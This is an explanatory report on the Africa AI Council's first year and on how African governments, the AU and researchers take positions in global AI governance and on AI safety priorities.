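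The Kigali summit ended without naming the members of the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa's steering committee, meeting in the city, approved the council's creation on 3 April, as Njoya (2025) reported in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*, and the declaration endorsed it the next day. According to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*, the committee told Smart Africa's staff to consult member states and bring an operating plan to the Transform Africa Summit, then due in July.

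That summit took place in Conakry, Guinea, in November instead. Smart Africa took nominations for the council until 12 September and received more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. Its board then formally established the council, seven months after the date first promised for naming the members. A press release, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), lists all the members.

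Seven members are the technology ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are "independent members":

- Paulin Basinga, Africa director of the Gates Foundation
- Karim Beguir, chief executive of the AI company InstaDeep
- Yasser Shaker, chief executive of the telecoms company Orange in the Middle East and Africa
- Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub
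- Akua Gyekye, Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa
- Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria and co-founder of the AI company Lelapa AI
- Walid Naffati, editor-in-chief of the Tunisian outlet Tunisie Haut Débit
- Alex Okosi, Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa

### What the council has done

The council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". It first met in person in March 2026, alongside the MWC telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director for AI, described progress on coordinating policy, building skills and forming partnerships. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions no specific decision or document.

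Six working groups support the council, covering infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. These match six of the declaration's seven headings, so nearly every commitment now has a group of experts who could take it up. The investment group would be the natural one to start work on the $60 billion fund, though it could only recommend a design.

On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, its partner for six years, launched an AI Leaders Collective to help the working groups. Officials, researchers and company executives will work in short "sprints", each addressing one question from a group's priorities. The announcement gave no dates for the first sprints and no method for choosing participants, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

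Searches up to early December 2026 found no recommendation, strategy or report by the council. The council would most likely publish on Smart Africa's website, so the lack of press coverage is only weak evidence that it has published nothing. If it has published nothing, that is a thin result for its first year, though seven ministers with full-time jobs were unlikely to work quickly.

AI safety has no working group of its own. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* urged the council to convene a temporary one to advise on the subject and set up a permanent regional task force. The declaration includes no channel for reporting AI failures, and such a task force could provide one.

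The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which Njaaga described in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, is separate from the Africa AI Council. It plans to advise governments on matters such as public participation and data ownership.

### Company seats and missing governments

Three of the council's eight independent members work for Google, Microsoft and Orange, which all sell services in Africa, so "independent" can only mean independent of governments. Gyekye's job at Microsoft is to deal with African governments. The council will advise on markets and governance, which could include how governments define an "African supplier" in their purchasing rules.

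The Gates Foundation has nothing to sell, but its funding gives it a different kind of influence. It supported the drafting of the declaration, paid for early work on the council, funds the Rwandan hub and now holds a council seat. The council might want the foundation's money in future, which could make it awkward to criticise the foundation's priorities.

One argument for giving companies these seats is that they know what data centres cost and which products fail, so a council without them might produce advice that nobody could carry out. They are also a minority on a body that can only advise. But the press release describes no rules on conflicts of interest. The council could deal with much of this problem by publishing its members' interests and having the company members stand aside when it discusses procurement.

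Governments are also unevenly represented. Smart Africa's board, which created the council, includes 42 heads of state, while 52 states signed the declaration. Between 10 and 13 signatory governments therefore have no seat on the board, depending on how many of the three AU members that did not sign have one. The AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy sits on the board and can partly represent those governments.

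The seven ministers come from all the main regions of the continent. Among the main markets, Kenya and Nigeria have a minister on the council, but South Africa and Egypt do not. News Ghana reported that Lerato Mataboge, who holds that AU post, said these four countries received over 83 per cent of Africa's AI startup funding in early 2025.

### The scientific panel, computing and national strategies

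The African AI Scientific Panel is the hardest commitment to trace because the declaration put nobody in charge of it. Neither the press release on the council nor Africapreneurs' report on the Collective mentions the panel, but either could have left it out even if it had been appointed, so its status remains unclear.

The signatories promised regional data centres on a shared network, with affordable access for universities and startups. Most of the known construction is commercial. Besides Cassava's sites, Nvidia has confirmed a 500-megawatt project near Casablanca, with 25 times the initial capacity of the Egyptian centre, according to Whitehead (2026) in *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*. Some computing is also hosted nationally, since UNDP has published lessons from six "country-hosted deployments". Governments were still "discussing" regional capacity in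 June 2026, according to Ndege (2026) in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*.

The best example of subsidised access also comes from outside government. The Rockefeller Foundation arranged for Cassava to provide computing to several of its grantees, which work in eight African countries. The arrangement does not entitle other institutions, such as a university in Lusaka, to the same terms.

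Commercial data centres also reopen the dispute about electricity. In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) accepted that African researchers cannot participate meaningfully in AI if they must rent all their computing power abroad, but warned that the electricity deals behind the new centres could create "private power islands inside public systems", where a data centre had reliable power while its neighbours still had blackouts. In Egypt, Elsewedy is to build substations and cables for the project. If these also serve homes and other businesses, AI spending will have added to basic infrastructure, as Kagame hoped it could.

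National strategies are difficult to credit to the declaration. News Ghana counted fewer than a dozen comprehensive ones in 2025. Egypt had published its second strategy that January, before the summit, and Ghana's covers the decade from 2023. Newer efforts are at an early stage. Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister on the council, set out a vision for a National AI Trust in June 2026, according to *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026). In November, ministers of the East African Community were considering a draft regional strategy, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). Such a strategy would fit the declaration's promise of cooperation between governments.

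C4IR Rwanda called the Kigali meeting the "inaugural" summit, which implies that others will follow. African leaders have since discussed AI at several gatherings, including the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, the Nairobi AI Forum and the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026. None of these was a second Global AI Summit on Africa, and it is unclear whether the organisers have set a date for one.

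## How to identify African positions in global AI governance

Officials and journalists often attribute the wishes of one body, government or person to "Africa". In May 2025 the AU Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation, held a policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa. The African Union titled its press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), and the closing communiqué did declare AI a strategic priority for the continent. But the participants, from over 40 African countries, included companies, academics and civil society as well as heads of state and ministers, and the press release records no vote or signature.

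The best way to judge such a claim is to ask who had to agree to the words.

### Ranking the sources

| Rank | Type of source | Whose position it is | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision of an AU organ | The AU's member states, through its formal procedures | AU Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 |
| 2 | Declaration signed by ministers or officials | The states that signed | Africa Declaration, April 2025 |
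| 3 | Joint statement in UN negotiations | The members of the negotiating group | A statement by a bloc of developing countries |
| 4 | Statement by an AU official | The AU Commission | A speech by its deputy chairperson |
| 5 | Statement by one government | That government | A speech by a country's UN ambassador |
| 6 | Work by researchers or civil society | Its authors | A proposal for an African AI safety institute |

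The Africa Declaration is good evidence of what 52 governments were willing to endorse, but it ranks below the AU strategy because it did not go through the AU's procedures. The Addis Ababa communiqué is harder to place, but it probably ranks just below the declaration, since ministers attended the meeting but no government is known to have signed the communiqué.

An AU common position, which member states formally agree to take in negotiations, would belong in the top row. Four days before UN talks opened in Geneva in July 2026, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) urged African delegations to arrive with a coordinated position based on the AU framework, which suggests that they did not yet have a common position on AI.

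At the UN, African states can speak together as the African Group, whose chair changes monthly. Such statements are easy to recognise; for example, *African Group Statement* (Sane, 2025), on weapons in outer space, names its speaker, Guinea-Bissau's ambassador, as the group's chair for October. Searches up to early December 2026 found no separate African Group statement on AI, but they were not exhaustive.

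African states also negotiate within the Group of 77 and China, a much larger bloc of developing countries. In Geneva, Uruguay delivered the group's statement on AI. The statement has more formal authority than an AU official's speech, but it is less specifically African, because Asian and Latin American governments had to accept it too.

One person can also belong in several rows. Kagame holds national, Smart Africa and UN-backed posts, but none of them gives him a mandate from all 55 AU members.

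A low rank does not indicate whether a source is right. A low-ranked source may also make criticisms that governments are unlikely to make of themselves. For example, Research ICT Africa, an African policy institute, wrote of a documented pattern in which states undermine democratic processes by regulating AI and deploying it at the same time.

### Five recurring positions

Selma Malika Haddadi, the AU Commission's deputy chairperson, set out all five of the positions below at the G20–AU AI for Africa Summit in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, so her speech, *Keynote Statement*, is the most convenient single source, despite its middling rank. The best test of how far other governments share the positions is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot make binding decisions. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers,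 according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

African officials want representation where others make the rules. Haddadi said that the AU's place at the G20 "is not courtesy" and that the AU, as a full member, was responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". In Geneva the Group of 77 (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*). In September South Africa wanted the General Assembly to commit the international community to developing one (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*).

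The choice of forum matters to smaller countries because each can speak for itself at the UN, while most depend on the AU to speak for them at the G20. Some larger countries also get their own invitations. For example, France involved Kenya and Egypt in summit discussions on AI in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

An African scientist on an independent expert panel can bring knowledge of African conditions but does not speak for African governments. This applies to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve three-year terms. At the General Assembly meeting on their appointment in February 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) stressed regional diversity.

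Haddadi told the Addis Ababa dialogue in May 2025 that Africa had 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and called for renewable-powered data centres and shared regional hubs. The Group of 77 wanted financing to be integral to AI governance, but it asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would not oblige rich countries to pay. The African Observatory on Responsible AI went further in a submission to the Dialogue, based on consultations with experts across the continent, and proposed a dedicated global fund for computing in the Global South, particularly in fragile states.

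The demand for control over data also weakened in the larger bloc. Haddadi spoke of "safeguarding our data as a strategic asset" and of turning knowledge into African-owned intellectual property. The Group of 77 saw merit only in "further exploring" the concept of "Data for Development". The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns more sharply that countries risk depending on foreign AI that companies have trained on those countries' own national data.

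In Cape Town, Haddadi said that "our work is incomplete" until AI systems work fluently in local languages, but the Group of 77 did not mention languages in its Geneva statement. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, did list "linguistic" implications of AI in their summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes. That summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, so it does not commit any government.

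African officials want rules that fit local conditions. Haddadi asked for "governance frameworks tailored to African realities", and the Group of 77 asked for "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own rules. One reason, according to Okolo and Raji, is the fear that copying the European Union's AI Act would produce rules that poorer states cannot enforce. But a government could also use policy space to avoid scrutiny. The African Observatory preferred flexible frameworks to detailed rules, but it also wanted enforceable global minimum standards and "redlines" grounded in human rights. Flexible frameworks and minimum standards can coexist if the standards are few. The Observatory's submission does not specify what the red lines would forbid.

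### The AI for Good Global Commission

Kagame has co-chaired the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission since July 2026 with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Africa has eight of the commission's seats, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members.

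The eight are most likely Kagame, the AU's Lerato Mataboge, the technology ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, the chief executive of the South African telecoms company MTN, the Egyptian head of UNESCO, and the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Only the first five represent African governments or the AU. The heads of UNESCO and the WTO answer to those organisations' members worldwide, and MTN's chief executive answers to the company's shareholders.

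Eight of the 44 members, or 18 per cent, are African, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population. Only eight members represent national governments, and four of those are African. But 27 members work for companies or investment firms, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The AI for Good Global Commission cannot make rules for any of them. Its *Strategic Overview* says the commission's task is to help "identify practical pathways" to trust and innovation, and mentions no power to make decisions or spend money. The commissioners meet annually.

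Influence would therefore have to come through persuasion and contacts, which may still have some value. Kagame can help to set the agenda, and the planned work already includes access to infrastructure, data in multiple languages and the concentration of computing power. He also gains regular access to the people who decide where to build data centres. At the Geneva summit he argued for investing in young Africans who develop AI tools, calling it "a win-win for everyone", as allAfrica reported.

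The ITU cites its older Broadband Commission as a precedent for the new body, and credits the Broadband Commission with shaping policy debates and mobilising investment for more than 15 years. The ITU helped to run that commission, so this is not a neutral assessment. At the new body's first meeting, commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical solutions, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Almost any of the 44 commissioners could have made these calls, so they are weak evidence of African influence. A specific recommendation from the African members that a company or donor then funded would be better evidence.

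### The African AI safety agenda

The official statements give less space to safety than to development, and the most detailed African proposals come from researchers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) sets out a plan and notes that the Africa Declaration "mentioned little" about AI safety. One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Qhala, which had helped produce the declaration.

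They define AI safety broadly, to cover serious threats from AI to people and the environment. Their examples include voice-cloning scams against mobile money users, fake content that worsens ethnic conflict, and discarded hardware that poisons informal recyclers. In one case, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. They also worry about jobs, since Kenya, Ghana and other countries have built call centres and similar services that AI can now replace.

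The plan has five parts:

1. Governments would base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal protection for the people most exposed to harm and a say for affected communities.
2. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach people how AI works and how to recognise fabricated content.
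4. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in more than 25 African languages.
5. An annual AU forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, would report on incidents and negotiate collectively with technology companies.

The forum has the strongest official backing because the AU strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security. The forum's yearly report would also provide some of the incident reporting that the Africa Declaration lacks. The strategy also called for an expert group on AI, peace and security, which the AU has since appointed.

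The institute would be harder to set up. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and the plan includes no cost estimate or funder for an institute. It could start with cheaper work, such as testing whether existing models give safe medical advice in Hausa or Amharic. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, from the February 2026 AI summit in India, could support such testing because they aim to expand evidence on the use and testing of frontier AI in the Global South. The African Observatory wants to see them carried out more fully.

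Governments could use the early warning system, which would scan social media, messaging and radio for "incendiary narratives", against their opponents. Elsewhere in the same paper, Segun and colleagues report activists' fears that the authorities in Zimbabwe and Uganda will misuse facial recognition in this way. Whoever runs the system would need to be independent of governments, and the plan leaves open who that would be.

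The paper also has little on loss of control. The term appears in a heading, but the section covers military drones, mercenaries and terrorist propaganda. An African institute that evaluated frontier models would have to address loss of control, because African users would be exposed to it wherever the developer was based.

### Evidence from an index and a survey

Segun and colleagues support their case with the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries. Africa had the lowest average score of any region for "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence in each country: government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. They found at least one kind in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed (26.8 per cent). Only Kenya had all three.

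The index measures documented activity, so it can't show how safe AI systems are in any country. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody was working on AI safety, especially where ministries publish little. A positive result doesn't prove much either. For example, part of Kenya's evidence was a passage in its digital plan calling for a future national AI plan that would ensure safety. The Global Center on AI Governance produced the index, and several people wrote both the index and the paper, so the paper is not an independent check.

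The main problem with these figures is their age. The researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the AU adopted its strategy. In 2024 South Africa published a draft policy framework with a section on safety and security, and Kenya took part in the launch of an international network of AI safety institutes. As of August 2025 Kenya was the network's only African member, and no African country had its own AI safety institute. So the claim that 30 countries showed no activity applies to 2023, and some of them may have become active since.

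*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2025 survey, mostly about AI education, with 156 responses from Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. About 49 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with AI policies and regulations. Asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69 per cent were unsure, 17 per cent said no and 14 per cent said yes.

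Many of the respondents who said no were probably wrong, because about 84 per cent of all respondents came from Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia, which Okolo and Raji list among the countries that had a strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Governments may therefore be presenting policies abroad that few people at home have heard of.

The survey's sample cannot support a claim about Africans in general. The researchers recruited people online through university networks, 57.8 per cent of the responses came from Ghana, and only about 14 respondents came from Kenya and Zambia combined. People outside universities may well know even less about AI policy, but the survey did not test that. Microsoft funded the study, though the findings on policy don't obviously favour the company.

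### Disagreements over priorities

The Group of 77 and the South Centre both called AI "first and foremost" a development issue. The Group of 77 recognised the importance of safe AI, human oversight and accountability, but none of its four priorities for future work (capacity-building, finance, practical partnerships and coordination within the UN) was about safety. Segun and colleagues want governments to deal with safety while they adopt AI, because a country with weak institutions is less able to repair the damage afterwards.

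These views conflict less than their slogans do. Before a clinic can benefit from a diagnostic tool, it needs to know whether the tool works in the local language, so testing serves development as well as safety. The harder choice is how to divide money and skilled staff, because an institute would compete for them with data centres and training. Segun and colleagues have the better argument on basic testing, because it costs little compared with a failed national system.

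Commentators also disagree about whether African states should take a common position. Research ICT Africa argued that without a binding common framework, they would keep negotiating individually with more powerful blocs. It wanted deals on data, minerals and infrastructure to follow domestic laws and AU policy rather than bilateral pressure. The African Observatory also favoured regional positions but warned that even these hide differences between countries and cultures. It pointed to AI guidelines that six French-speaking West African countries had developed with the AU's development agency.

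The East African Community's draft strategy could help or hinder a common African position, depending on whether it builds on the AU strategy. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not sign the Africa Declaration but belong to the Community, so its strategy could bring them in. But Rwanda is also a member, and its conflict with the Congo may make agreement difficult. Countries that can attract investors or summit invitations on their own also have less reason to wait for the rest of the continent.

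The last dispute is about foreign companies. Segun and colleagues warned of dependence on both American and Chinese suppliers, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Civil society groups were harsher in a joint statement, which CIPESA (2026) published before the Dialogue. They argued that the current path of AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development".

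AU officials do not go that far. Haddadi said that sovereignty means "entering in partnerships from a position of strength", not isolation. This is a more realistic aim, since no African country makes the advanced chips that its data centres need. But few African governments have much bargaining power when they negotiate alone. The proposal for AU members to negotiate jointly with technology companies over prices, security and the use of African data would be a practical step towards the position Haddadi describes.
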